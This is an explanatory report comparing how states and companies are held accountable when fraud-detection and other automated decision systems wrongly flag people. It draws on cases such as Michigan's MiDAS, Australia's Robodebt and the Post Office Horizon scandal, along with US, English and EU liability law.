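# Accountability for AI failures in state-funded and private deployment

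## What counts as state-funded AI, and what accountability consists of

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system or a simpler automated one fails, accountability concerns who has to explain the failure, who compensates the people harmed, whether the system stays in use, and whether anyone is penalized. Banks use such systems to screen payments, and insurers use them to screen claims. States use them in fields including health, welfare, criminal justice and surveillance, according to the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights in *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025). Government use is growing fast. US federal agencies reported more than 3,600 uses of AI in 2025, five times the number for 2023, though Brookings, in *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), attributes some of that growth to clearer reporting guidance.

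A person whom an AI system wrongly accuses of fraud may fare better or worse depending on whether the state or a company backed the system. Finding out requires careful definitions, because "state-funded" covers several different arrangements and people use "accountability" to mean many different things.

### Four degrees of state involvement

Fraud-detection software is a good example because tax offices, benefit agencies, banks and insurers all use it, and it can fail in the same way in each setting, by flagging an honest person.

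An ordinary commercial sale is the baseline. Quantexa, a London data company, sells a platform that links scattered records and searches them for suspicious connections. Banks and insurers use it to detect financial crime and fraud, according to Startups Magazine's *British Patient Capital invests in Quantexa as part of Series C funding*. Quantexa is the supplier, which develops or sells the system, and the bank or insurer is the user organisation, which uses it on people. If the software wrongly flags a policyholder, the dispute is between the policyholder and the insurer, and the supplier is only indirectly involved.

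The state can also build the system itself. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) pays Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people on low incomes, and lends new claimants an advance before their first payment. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a transparency record from December 2025, describes a program that estimates how likely each request for an advance is to be fraudulent. High-risk requests go to an employee, mixed with others from a control group. The employee decides whether to pay without seeing a risk score or knowing that the model made the referral. No outside company took part, so unlike in the commercial sale, there is no supplier to sue or to share the blame, and no other customer who might notice the same fault.

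Public bodies buy AI more often than they build it, at least in the United States. Brookings found that contractors helped develop 72% of the deployed federal systems for which agencies disclosed the developer, and agencies built the other 28% alone, although most entries in the federal inventory don't include this information. In Britain, *Cutting edge data and AI tech to help government hunt down fraudsters* announced a £4 million government contract with Quantexa to find fraud across the public sector. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, followed with a £175 million deal that includes fraud detection, as Think Digital Partners reported in *HMRC signs £175m Quantexa deal to build sovereign AI and data platform* (2026). Quantexa also serves banks, but a government buyer can tax and fine people, whereas an insurer can only refuse their claims. Public bodies don't always set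 out to buy AI. The US audit office, GAO, found in *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) that vendors sometimes introduce it to agencies without being asked.

A state may instead own the company that runs the system. *Robogovt* (Ng, 2025) describes how Post Office Ltd, which the British government wholly owns, relied on Horizon, an accounting system designed by Fujitsu. Bugs in Horizon produced false shortfalls in branch accounts, which the Post Office treated as evidence of crime, although Horizon was not fraud-detection software. Between 2000 and 2014, 736 sub-postmasters, the people who ran the branches, faced wrongful prosecution for theft, fraud or false accounting. Formally, the Post Office was a company using another company's product, much like a commercial customer, but its only shareholder was the state. State ownership has become more common among the world's 500 largest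 firms, rising from 34 firms in 2000 to 126 in 2023, according to the OECD data in Global NAPs' *State Owned Enterprises/ Public Private Partnerships*.

Finally, the state may provide only finance. British Patient Capital, part of the state-owned British Business Bank, put £15 million into Quantexa in a funding round led by a Canadian teachers' pension fund, according to British Business Bank's *British Patient Capital announces £15m investment in Quantexa’s $175 million Series F*. This changes nothing for the customer of a bank that licenses Quantexa's software, because the bank still decides whom to block and the state is one of several investors in the supplier. It is debatable whether this should count as state involvement at all, but the argument for counting it is that public money helped pay for the product.

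Quantexa sells to the tax authority and to private banks, and it has a public investor, so "state-funded" is useful for describing a deployment but not a company. A deployment is one organisation's use of one system on a particular group of people. It is state-funded if a public body built, bought or financed the system, or owns it through a state company. It is private if a company sells the system commercially or runs it for its own business. The categories can overlap. A bank's use of Quantexa's software falls into both, which is a reason to record the degree of state involvement in each case.

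The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, reproduced in Shift's *Pillar 1*, also grade these ties, but differently. States should take "additional steps" over firms they own, control or substantially support, should oversee firms they hire to deliver services affecting human rights, and need only "promote respect" for those rights among firms they buy from. According to the commentary, the case for state action strengthens as a company gets closer to the state or relies more on taxpayers. The principles cover what states ought to prevent but do not set out who pays when prevention fails.

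### The four parts of accountability

Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, gave the definition of accountability that best fits this subject. In his 2007 article *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, he defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. If DWP wrongly refuses an advance, it is the actor, and the forum might be a tribunal, a parliamentary committee or the national auditor. For an insurer, the forum might be a court or a financial regulator.

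Bovens requires only that consequences be possible, and they can come from someone other than the forum. For example, an ombudsman who cannot punish anybody may publish a finding, and parliament may then press the minister to act on it.

After a failure, accountability in this sense has four parts. Compensation is money for the people harmed. Disclosure means telling them, a regulator or the public that the system failed. Withdrawal takes the system out of use. A penalty is a sanction on whoever was responsible, such as a fine, a dismissal or a prosecution, and it need not bring the victims anything. Compensation and penalties match the civil remedies, fines and disciplinary measures on Bovens's list of consequences, and withdrawal resembles the power he says some forums have to block or amend an actor's decisions.

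Disclosure supplies the facts that a forum needs, but Bovens is explicit that transparency alone does not amount to accountability, because information can be public without anyone in particular examining it. Disclosure can also be incomplete. DWP's published record of its advances model is fairly detailed on how staff handle referrals, but the department withheld 17 entries, including the model's architecture and the data behind it, under a freedom-of-information exemption for law enforcement. The record also describes a working system, and reporting that the system had failed would be a separate act, so incident disclosure needs its own term.

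One part of accountability can occur without the others. Ng notes that Australia's government paid A$112 million to settle a class action over Robodebt, its automated welfare-debt scheme, without admitting liability. An assessment based only on compensation would rate that case quite differently from one based on admission of fault.

### Recall, cancellation and reversal

Withdrawal needs dividing further, because "they scrapped the system" can mean several things.

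A recall applies to every user of a system. The EU AI Act's *Article 3* defines it as any measure that aims to return a system to its supplier, take it out of service or disable it once user organisations have it. (The Act uses "withdrawal" more narrowly than usual, to mean keeping a system in the supply chain off the market.) Cancellation is one user organisation's decision to stop using a system, and it binds nobody else. If HMRC dropped Quantexa's software, every bank could go on using it. When a system has only one user, as DWP's does, cancellation has the same effect as a recall.

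Cancellation is also weak evidence of failure. FedScoop reported in *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* that about 9% of the uses in the 2025 US federal inventory had already ended. In April 2026, agencies had to bring certain "high-impact" uses up to minimum standards of risk management or stop them. But agencies also retire systems because a pilot has ended or a better product has become available.

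Reversal means undoing what a system has already done, which neither recall nor cancellation does. This matters less with a car, since repairing the brake ends the danger. But a fraud detection system makes decisions about people, and those stay in force after the software is gone, so the debts remain on record and the deductions from wages continue.

Michigan's unemployment agency used a fraud system, MiDAS, that treated any discrepancy in a person's data as evidence of illegal conduct and automatically found against them. According to Ng, it wrongly identified more than 40,000 residents as suspected fraudsters between 2013 and 2015. The state seized tax refunds, took money from wages and charged penalties of four times the sum supposedly owed. In a 2017 settlement, the agency agreed to stop using the automated functions without human review, which is a partial cancellation. It also agreed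 to reverse certain fraud findings and refund the money. Human review alone would have made future claimants safer but left the people already accused still owing money.

Reversing a decision does not repair all the harm it caused. Some 1,100 of those accused in Michigan filed for bankruptcy, and a refund does not give back a lost home; only compensation can address that. Reversal also requires power over the decision itself. A supplier can disable its software, but only the authority or a court can cancel a tax debt. In the Post Office case, the decisions included criminal convictions, which even the company that had relied on the software could not undo.

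### The comparison, and what confounds it

An exact comparison would hold the failure fixed and change only the payer or the operator. Suppose a tax authority and an insurer each run the same fraud software with the same settings, and each wrongly flags a thousand honest people, who all lose the same amount. Any difference in what those people receive, or in what the organisation has to reveal, then comes from who ran the system. A separate test would keep the insurer as operator and change only who funds its supplier. Evidence from one test does not settle the other, because a state that only invests has none of the legal powers of a state that operates the system.

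Real cases fall well short of this, mainly because public bodies do different work. Brookings' analysis found that more than half of the AI uses the US Social Security Administration reported for 2025 support services and benefits, while 54% of the Justice Department's support law enforcement. These figures omit war and espionage because the federal inventory excludes the Defense Department and parts of the intelligence community, according to FedScoop. Few companies do comparable work. So if wrongly accused benefit claimants receive less compensation than wrongly blocked bank customers, the state's legal position might explain the difference, but so might the small sums involved or the claimants' inability to afford a lawyer. Health care, which accounts for 45% of reported uses at the Department of Veterans Affairs, allows a fairer comparison because public and private hospitals do much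 the same work.

Public bodies also often hold a monopoly over people who cannot leave. A customer treated badly by one insurer can usually try another, but a claimant has no other benefits office to go to, and a taxpayer cannot opt out of the tax authority. Some private firms are in a similar position. Credit bureaus, for example, score people who never chose them. Comparing a public agency with a credit bureau therefore shows the effect of public control more clearly than comparing it with a shop.

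Whether a comparison of state-funded and private AI should control for monopoly depends on the question. If a legislator is deciding whether the state should run a system at all, the effects of monopoly should count, because the monopoly comes with state operation. Testing whether public funding itself weakens accountability requires separating out those effects first.

### Rule-based automation and machine learning

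Several of the best-documented public failures did not involve AI in the current sense. In rule-based automation, a computer applies instructions written by people, such as issuing a debt notice if two income records disagree. In machine learning, an algorithm uses past cases supplied by developers to fit a statistical model, which then scores new cases. DWP's fraud model uses machine learning. Public Law Project's *DWP accounts reveal algorithm used to stop Universal Credit payments* described an earlier trial of the technique as prediction from historical data without explicit programming by a human. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) put the legal boundary near this divide. Fraud detection trained on labelled transactions counts as AI, while fixed human-written rules and predictions that amount to taking an average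 do not. Some expert systems that reason from encoded knowledge also count, and the guidelines are not binding. ICCL's *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* objects that the Commission excludes some systems it concedes are technically machine learning, merely because a basic statistical rule could match their performance. MiDAS, which Ng calls an AI system, would probably fall outside the definition.

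Failures of simple automation are relevant to AI accountability because a person who receives a false debt notice faces the same agency and courts whichever technique produced it. For a similar reason, Mark and Morison (2025), in *Governing AI Decision-Making*, study "algorithmic decision making" as a single category, and count both Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal among its failures. But the technique does affect how hard it is to prove a failure. An administrator can trace a database query step by step, as Brookings observes, while the reasoning behind a model's flag may be hard to explain or reproduce. A court can read a written rule and find it unlawful, but victims of a learned model may struggle to show even what went wrong. The record of rule-based failures therefore probably makes accountability look easier than it will be for machine learning.

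## Why theory expects a difference, and in which direction

The usual economic account of liability assumes that an organisation weighs its costs. If an insurer has to compensate every customer its software wrongly accuses, it will pay for better testing as long as this costs less than the compensation it avoids. Scholars disagree about whether a tax office or benefits agency would do the same. Some think the state escapes the pressures that keep companies careful, while others think it faces pressures that companies do not.

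### Damages paid out of taxes

When a public body pays for harming someone, the money comes from taxpayers, not from the officials responsible. The American legal scholar Daryl Levinson argued in 2000 that liability therefore does not make governments more careful, because they respond to votes rather than money. Rosenthal, in *A Theory of Governmental Damages Liability* (2007), sets out Levinson's argument in order to answer it. In one of Levinson's examples, a regulation would give six of ten citizens $2,000 each and cost the other four $4,000 each, so it does $16,000 of harm for $12,000 of benefit. If the government fully compensates the four losers and spreads the bill evenly, everyone pays $1,600 in tax. Each of the six winners is still $400 ahead, and they are the majority, so the regulation passes. Levinson added that compensation may even make such policies more common, because people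 who are compensated have less reason to oppose them.

A fraud-detection program could fit this pattern. If it saves most taxpayers a little money and wrongly accuses a few thousand claimants, the majority may have no financial reason to want a more careful program, even if the state compensates every victim.

Rosenthal had been a senior official in Chicago's city government, and his experience there did not match Levinson's theory. The city paid for risk managers and a legal department that fought claims hard, which officials who cared nothing about damages would not have done. Rosenthal argues that politicians resent damages because they would rather spend the money on things that win votes, and claimants who think they are owed a payment are not grateful for it. His main evidence is that the federal government and 49 states have passed statutes that substantially protect them from injury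 claims. Trial lawyers lobby against such limits, and he knows of no organised lobby outside government that has asked for them, so he concludes that politicians themselves must see a benefit in limiting damages.

This is good evidence that politicians dislike paying damages, but weaker evidence that they respond by preventing harm, since an immunity statute avoids the same payments and may cost less. Rosenthal expects liability to produce more prevention than no liability would, but not necessarily the right amount. A city that spends more on investigating police misconduct can hire fewer officers, and voters may mind that more.

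Another legal scholar, Myriam Gilles, defended damages by arguing that lawsuits bring embarrassing facts to light. Rosenthal doubts that they often do. Neither Watergate nor the Iran-Contra affair came out through an injury claim, and the Los Angeles police beating of Rodney King outraged the public well before any civil suit. He adds that if Gilles is right, officials will pay extra to settle embarrassing cases and can seal the agreements to keep the details quiet. That would increase victims' compensation but reduce public disclosure. But a fault in a fraud-detection model is much harder to see than a videotaped beating, so lawsuits may do more to expose AI failures than they did in Rosenthal's examples.

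### An illustration with invented figures

Suppose a fraud-detection system has a fault that could cause a 100 million loss, and a fix costing 10 million would cut the chance of that loss by 20 percentage points. A firm that would bear the whole loss expects the fix to save it 20 million, so it makes the fix.

Now suppose a public agency runs the same system, and only a tenth of the loss would come out of its own budget. The central treasury or the victims would bear the rest. The fix would cost the agency 10 million and save it an expected 2 million, so the agency head will make the fix only if it also reduces expected political damage by the equivalent of at least 8 million. Since the fix lowers the chance of failure by only 20 percentage points, the scandal following a failure would have to be as bad for the agency head as losing at least 40 million from the budget.

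Levinson's argument implies that even the 2 million may matter little to an official. Rosenthal would expect it to matter more, because the official could have spent it on something popular. Either way, most of the incentive has to come from politics.

The firm's incentive depends on the assumption that it bears the whole loss. If it expects to bear less than half, the fix saves it less than 10 million and is no longer worth making.

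### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two responses to a declining service. People can leave, which he called exit, or they can complain and press for improvement, which he called voice. Benefit claimants mostly have only voice. Sill (2026), in *Government agencies must be held responsible for negative outcomes from their use*, gives the example of a screening system that wrongly marks an application as suspicious, delaying payment during the review. The agency loses no income by treating applicants badly, and it may save money while it withholds payment.

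Gehlbach's *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* gives a reason to doubt that people complain more effectively when they cannot leave. In its game-theoretic model, voice means taking part in setting an organisation's policy, and it earns members a share of what everyone gains when they stay. If they could never have left, there is no such gain to share, which suggests that claimants who cannot leave have little to bargain with.

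The best objection is that exit may not improve accountability much. According to Hirschman (1974), in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, buyers switch to another maker when a car is unattractive but protest when it is dangerous. Protest takes time, and people are tempted to leave it to others, but he thought that some find it rewarding in itself when the public interest is at stake. A producer also learns far more from complaints than from silent departures, especially when nobody yet understands how to provide the service well. If customers merely move among equally bad suppliers, each supplier gains as many as it loses and learns nothing. This could easily happen with AI. If a bank's software wrongly flags a customer, she may move to another bank that uses the same software and never learn that software was the problem.

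Exit also matters between a supplier and the organisation that buys from it. Hirschman observed that a firm that has spent time and money teaching a specialised supplier its needs will find it expensive to switch, and so has more reason to complain than to leave. This applies to tax authorities and banks alike, so the ability to exit differs much more between claimants and customers than between public and private buyers of AI.

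### The threat of closure

A company that causes enough harm may go bankrupt, lose its licence or abandon the business. When Rosenthal reviewed legal briefs for Chicago, he used to delete the argument that liability might lead cities to give up policing or firefighting, because no politician would propose doing so. Liability is similarly unlikely to make a government close a benefits agency.

The US Supreme Court relied on a related contrast in *Richardson v. McKnight* (1997), a case about guards at a privately run prison. It reasoned that a prison company with overly aggressive guards would have to pay damages, which would raise its costs and might lead to a rival replacing it. Government employees, the Court said, answer through elected officials to voters, who rarely think about individual departments.

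But the people responsible can lose their jobs even if the agency survives. Rosenthal notes that the Court identified no civil-service rule preventing governments from firing employees who cause harm. Financial penalties are less of a threat to these employees, because public employers nearly always pay damages awarded against their staff.

Large companies have some protection from closure too. Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer (2025), in *Profitable Misconduct, Corporate Governance, and Law Enforcement*, note that authorities may avoid heavy sanctions for fear of hurting innocent people who depend on the firm, and that political forces may protect companies considered important. A benefits agency's risk of closure is probably closer to a major bank's than to a software start-up's.

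### Elections, inquiries and rights

The argument for expecting more accountability from the state is that it answers to more people, in more ways. Voters can remove a government, and members of parliament can question its ministers. Courts can review whether an agency acted lawfully, and freedom-of-information laws let outsiders request its documents. Constitutional rights bind public bodies but mostly do not bind companies, so a person denied a fair hearing by an agency may have a complaint that an insurer's customer lacks. Rosenthal thinks political pressure often gives officials enough reason to be careful about ordinary injuries, so adding liability in those cases would achieve little and take money from public services.

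Elections are an imprecise way to hold governments accountable for AI failures, however. Few people vote based on a government's fraud software, and the people it harms are a minority, often an unpopular one. Rosenthal suspects that statutes barring prisoners from damages reflect prisoners' lack of political influence, and people accused of benefit fraud may lack it too. Senior officials also have an incentive to hide problems from the politicians above them.

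Freedom-of-information laws have exemptions, like the one DWP used for its advances model. Judicial review can stop an unlawful practice but may offer little once the agency has stopped it. Even people whose constitutional rights were violated may not be compensated. In *Schweiker v. Chilicky* (1988), the US Supreme Court refused to allow damages for the further consequences of wrongly denied disability benefits, because Congress had already provided a remedy that covered only the benefits. Under that rule, a claimant who lost a home while waiting could recover the missed payments but not compensation for the home.

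If public scrutiny makes the state more accountable, the effect should be clearest in disclosure, withdrawal and the reversal of decisions. Compensation depends more on whether the law allows a claim.

### Ability to pay and duty to pay

A state can raise taxes to compensate victims, whereas a company may run out of money. Rosenthal notes that shareholders can lose only what they invested, but taxpayers must fund essentially unlimited liability. Suppose the firm in the illustration is a start-up with assets of 30 million. It cannot lose more than that, so the fix is worth only 6 million to it and it takes the risk. If the failure then happens, at least 70 million of the victims' losses go uncompensated.

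A state does not always have to pay a judgment, even when it has the money. The US Constitution forbids payments from the Treasury that Congress has not authorised. In a case that reached the Supreme Court in 1901, claimants had won judgments, but while the appeals were pending, Congress forbade payment. The Court held that no court could enforce the judgments.

After an explosion and fire at Texas City, the Supreme Court ruled in 1953 that the federal government was immune. Congress then voted to compensate the victims anyway, but capped payments at $25,000 per claimant. According to Rosenthal, the government paid $17.1 million, while estimates of total losses ranged from $300 million to several billion. The payments covered less than 6% of the lowest estimate, although Congress had excluded losses that insurance already covered. A bankrupt company might have paid at least as much, but its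 victims usually cannot get a legislature to compensate them.

### Limits of deterrence against companies

Many firms do not pay for all the harm they cause, so comparing the state with one that does would be unfair. Besides limited liability, Admati and colleagues blame fines that are too small, enforcers with fewer resources than the companies they pursue, and responsibility so diffuse that no individual is clearly to blame. They cite an estimate that only a third of frauds at large listed corporations ever come to light. If the firm in the illustration had the same chance of getting caught, its expected bill for a failure would fall from 100 million to about 33 million. The fix would then save the firm less than 7 million, so the firm would not pay 10 million for it. The fix would be worthwhile only if the firm owed at least 150 million whenever it was caught. AI errors may come to light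 more or less often than frauds.

Raising fines may not deter companies from harmful activity. Admati and colleagues model a manager who divides a company's effort between a socially beneficial activity and a harmful one, while shareholders design the manager's pay to maximise profit after fines. When the government raises fines, shareholders can adjust the contract so that the harmful activity remains attractive to the manager, which undoes much or all of the deterrent effect. If the government fines the manager personally, the company can offset the fine by offering the manager a larger stake in its shares, or insurance.

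Their results also suggest a conflict between disclosure and penalties. Regulators often reduce fines for companies that report their own misconduct, and in May 2025 the US Justice Department's criminal division promised not to charge companies that report themselves, cooperate fully and put things right. In the model, large reductions in penalties can increase total harm even if they lead to earlier disclosure, because they make misconduct more profitable until it is disclosed.

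The model assumes that enforcement is too weak to make misconduct unprofitable, so it cannot show how common that situation is. It also concerns deliberate choices, so it applies well to a company that knowingly skips testing to save money, but less well to one that tested its system and missed a fault.

### Evidence for each premise

Legal texts and court decisions can show when a state has to pay and whether its suppliers share its protection, but not whether officials become more careful as a result. Case histories are more useful for that because they record the order of events. If an agency abandoned a system only after a lawsuit exposed internal documents, that would support Gilles, whereas abandoning it after press coverage or a parliamentary inquiry would support Rosenthal's view that officials respond mainly to politics. Records of commercial failures can show whether customers left,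 whether fines were large enough to matter and whether the supplier could pay.

Defence procurement can show how well public scrutiny works when much of the information is secret, and Chinese public projects can show how well it works without competitive national elections. If Chinese agencies abandon failed systems as readily as agencies in democracies do, elections are probably not the main reason agencies withdraw them. Public registers can show how often agencies drop systems even though the people affected cannot switch to another provider, but they seldom record why.

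Researchers can study whether penalties work as well on agencies as on firms. The political scientists David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro, for example, compared public and private owners subject to the same environmental rules. Survey experiments can test whether people blame officials enough to create the political consequences that the agency head in the illustration would need to face.

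## Claims for damages against public bodies and their software suppliers

Someone wrongly accused of fraud because of software may seek damages from the organisation that used it, the firm that supplied it, or both. If an insurer used the software, its customer can sue for breach of contract. Blaming the software would do little to help the insurer's defence. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) notes a case in which a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

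A benefit claimant usually has no contract with the benefits agency, so the obvious claim is for negligence, meaning carelessness that breaches a legal duty to the person harmed. But common-law courts are reluctant to award negligence damages for purely financial losses, which are what most wrongly accused claimants suffer first. The claimant therefore has a weaker case than the insurer's customer, even without any special protection for the state.

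### Sovereign immunity in the United States

Under sovereign immunity, people can sue a state only where it has consented, usually by statute. The US federal government gave broad consent in the Federal Tort Claims Act (described in the Congressional Research Service's *Tort Suits Against Federal Contractors*, 2014). The Act makes the government liable for negligence and some other civil wrongs roughly as a private person would be, but never for punitive damages.

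Congress kept the government's immunity in several situations. The most important for software is the discretionary function exception, which covers decisions that the law leaves to officials' judgement, even if they abuse it. The Supreme Court relied on this exception when it ruled against the victims of the Texas City explosion. In later cases, it limited the exception to choices that involve policy considerations, such as how to weigh safety against cost. The exception does not apply when officials ignore a specific legal instruction, because the law leaves them no choice.

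If a federal agency sets its fraud software to flag more people, knowing that this will catch more fraud but also accuse more honest claimants, it has made a policy choice that the discretionary function exception probably covers. If a regulation requires an employee to check every flag and the agency skips the check, the exception should not apply. A decision to shorten testing to save money is harder to classify, because the agency can present it as a budget decision and the plaintiff can call it carelessness.

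Outsourcing creates another gap because the Act covers the negligence of federal employees but not of contractors. A claimant harmed by a contractor's coding error may therefore have no claim against the government for that error. Contractors helped develop most of the deployed federal AI systems whose developers are known.

The Act also does not cover violations of the Constitution. The Supreme Court once allowed some people to sue federal officers personally for damages over such violations, but it almost ended the practice in *Egbert v. Boule* (2022), according to the Federalist Society's *State Court Docket Watch* (2022). A new claim of this kind now generally needs authorisation from Congress.

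### Duty of care in England and Australia

Britain gave up most of the Crown's immunity from injury claims in 1947, so the main dispute in England is whether a public authority owes the claimant a duty of care. Qian (2026), in *Challenging a 'Hurt First, Fix Later' Algorithmic System*, argues that authorities should owe welfare recipients this duty when designing and operating fraud-detection software.

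The argument starts from *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), in which boys escaped from the custody of a borstal, an institution for young offenders, and damaged a yacht. The Home Office argued that loose supervision was part of a policy of teaching the boys responsibility. The House of Lords accepted that running an open institution was a policy matter, but held that supervising the boys was an operational task that required reasonable care. By analogy, a government's decision to use software to look for benefit fraud would be a policy matter, while sending debt notices to addresses it knows are out of date would be an operational one.

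Design is harder to classify as policy or operation. Deciding what evidence is enough to accuse a claimant looks like policy, but turning that decision into working code looks like operation. Qian reads *Dutton v Bognor Regis* (1972) as authority that the design of a system is an aspect of its operation. If that is right, an agency could not avoid liability merely because the fault was in the software from the start.

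*Dutton* is a weak precedent for suing an agency that wrongly reclaims money from a claimant. The court held a council liable to a homeowner after its inspector had approved defective foundations, but the House of Lords overruled the decision in 1990, largely because the homeowner's loss was financial. The loss of wrongly reclaimed money is also financial. *Jones v Department of Employment* (1988) is even less helpful. In that case, the Court of Appeal held that an official who had wrongly refused unemployment benefit owed the claimant no duty of care, partly because the claimant could appeal.

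English judges have also moved away from the distinction between policy and operation, as Qian acknowledges. They now tend to ask whether a private person would owe a duty in the same circumstances. This test may help a claimant who develops a psychiatric illness after an agency wrongly pursues them for debt, since negligence law has long covered some psychiatric injuries, but it helps less if the claimant only lost money.

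Australian law might have developed differently, but the Robodebt class action settled before the court ruled on its negligence claim. Claimants who allege misfeasance in public office do not have to establish a duty of care, but they have to prove that an official knew of the illegality or was reckless about it.

Qian argues that liability would not make officials too cautious if their duty were clear, because they would know what the law required of them. That depends on courts defining the duty clearly, and the difficulty over design suggests that it would remain unclear for years.

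### Product liability in the European Union

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) avoids the question of duty by making manufacturers liable, without proof of fault, for defective products, expressly including software. Under Article 7(2), which Blycha and colleagues cite, courts deciding whether a product is defective consider its foreseeable use and its ability to keep learning after sale. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm.

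Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write these rules into national law. The rules apply to products that reach the market or enter service after that date, so the 1985 directive still governs older systems. If a member state misses the deadline, victims generally cannot rely on the new directive itself in a claim against a private supplier, though they can sometimes rely on it against the state or a body under its control.

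The directive will do little for people harmed by a wrong official decision. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. Purely financial loss and discrimination do not qualify on their own. A benefits claimant whose payments stop because of a software defect therefore cannot use the directive to recover them, and a customer whose bank wrongly freezes an account cannot use it to recover purely financial losses. Either could claim for a depressive illness, but would have to link it to the defect.

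Systems that an agency builds for itself may fall outside the directive. If a product has never been on the market, the rules apply only once someone uses it in the course of a commercial activity, and deciding benefit claims is unlikely to count as one. The directive is more useful in health care, where patients injured by a diagnostic program have the same claim against its supplier whether they were treated in a public or a private hospital.

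The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make fault-based claims easier. It would have let courts order suppliers and organisations using AI to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and sometimes presume that a defendant's fault had led to the system's output. The Commission intended this to help people suing public authorities as well as companies. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so later that year. Claims against public bodies over wrong decisions therefore still depend mainly on each country's own law.

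### The claim against Michigan over MiDAS

Victims of MiDAS, Michigan's unemployment fraud system, sued the state, its officials and its suppliers over the same failure, so the case allows an unusually direct comparison of claims against public bodies and suppliers. Carr (2024) reports in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* that the state commissioned the system after a recession left its unemployment agency owing the federal government $3.8 billion.

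When MiDAS found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire. According to *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* (2020), a decision of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, the system recorded intentional fraud if the claimant did not reply within 10 days online or 14 days by post. Some answers also led to a fraud finding, even when the claimant denied giving false information on purpose. Patti Jo Cahoo missed a questionnaire in her online account, and the agency demanded that she repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a $28,380 penalty. The judge called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence" because it followed fixed rules.

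Michigan's unemployment agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015. Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017) reports that, according to an initial state review, the fraud findings were wrong in 93% of the cases it examined. Despite this error rate, compensation beyond refunds took more than eight years.

Grant Bauserman was one of the claimants who sued the state in 2015. The agency had demanded $19,910 from him and taken his tax refund, then accepted that he had done nothing wrong and returned the money. He sought damages for the violation of his right to due process, which requires proper notice and a chance to be heard before the state takes someone's property. The agency argued first that the claims were filed too late, and then that ordinary benefit appeals were a sufficient remedy.

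In 2019, Michigan's Supreme Court excluded many victims by ruling that claimants had to act within six months of first losing property. This limited the class to people whose first loss came on or after 9 March 2015, according to MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024). Someone whose wages the agency had started taking in 2014 was too late, even if they had not known how the system worked.

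In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court held by four votes to three that people can claim damages from the state for violations of the state constitution. They cannot do so if the constitution assigns enforcement of the right to another branch of government, or if another branch has already provided an adequate remedy. The majority found that benefit appeals were not an adequate remedy because the claimants were challenging how the agency had taken their property, not just its decisions about eligibility. Two of the dissenting justices objected that only the legislature may create a right to damages.

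The court also held that governmental immunity is no defence to such claims, as the Institute for Justice's *Michigan* notes. Michigan therefore allows damages more readily than the federal system, which denied them to the claimants in *Schweiker v. Chilicky*.

The state settled for $20 million within three months of the ruling, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024. MIRS reported that 3,206 of the 8,205 eligible people had filed claims. After lawyers' fees and other costs, about $13.2 million remained for these claimants. Of this, $8.8 million was for economic losses, or roughly $2,700 each, and 969 people were due an average of about $4,100 more for hardships such as eviction and bankruptcy. Every claimant received more than the state had seized from them. But the claimants were only about 8% of the 40,000 people the agency initially thought the system had affected, although some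 of the others had received refunds.

Claims against individual officials failed. In June 2023, a federal appeals court held that two agency supervisors had qualified immunity, which protects US officials from damages unless they violated a right that earlier law had clearly established (FindLaw, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*.). The remaining claimants had received notices and could have appealed before losing any money, and the court found no precedent from which the supervisors would have known that this was inadequate. It did not decide whether the notices were constitutional.

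The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency later settled another class action, over its attempts to reclaim benefits it had paid during the pandemic. Its *Michiganders benefit from UIA reforms inspired by pandemic era lawsuit* (2025) reports a settlement of $55 million for more than 23,000 workers and credits the case with prompting reforms. This suggests that damages claims can change how an agency behaves, but the agency's own account is weak evidence of how much.

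### Whether suppliers should count as state actors

Crawford and Schultz argued in *AI Systems as State Actors* (2019) that US courts should hold suppliers of government decision systems to the same constitutional duties as the government. They studied lawsuits over software that set disabled people's care hours, rated teachers and assessed the risk posed by defendants. In Arkansas, an algorithm cut the weekly home care of Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, from 56 hours to 32. Recipients won a court order against the state's use of the system, but they had sued only the agency. No supplier in these cases faced liability for the constitutional harm until victims of MiDAS sued three suppliers.

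The US Constitution mostly restricts governments, but courts may treat a private party as a "state actor" if it performs a function that traditionally belongs exclusively to the state, if the state compels its conduct, or if the two act jointly. People can then sue it for damages under Section 1983, a federal civil rights statute.

In their main analogy, Crawford and Schultz compare a firm whose software supplies the reasoning behind an official decision to a private doctor under contract to treat prisoners. The Supreme Court held such a doctor to be a state actor in *West v. Atkins* (1988). The prisoners could not go to another doctor, and the state could not shed its duty to provide care by hiring a contractor. Crawford and Schultz see the firm as more like that doctor than like the maker of a scalpel. They would not extend the argument to general-purpose products such as word processors,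 or even to general-purpose AI.

Crawford and Schultz also argue that suing the supplier gives courts access to evidence and to the party best able to fix the fault. When teachers in Houston challenged their ratings, no school district employee could explain the scores. The supplier, SAS Institute, let one expert examine the program, but only at its own office and on its own laptop, with a pen and paper for notes. But a supplier's errors can sometimes be discovered without suing it. In the Arkansas case, by Crawford and Schultz's own account, the claimants sued only the state, and their side still found mistakes in the software after examining its code.

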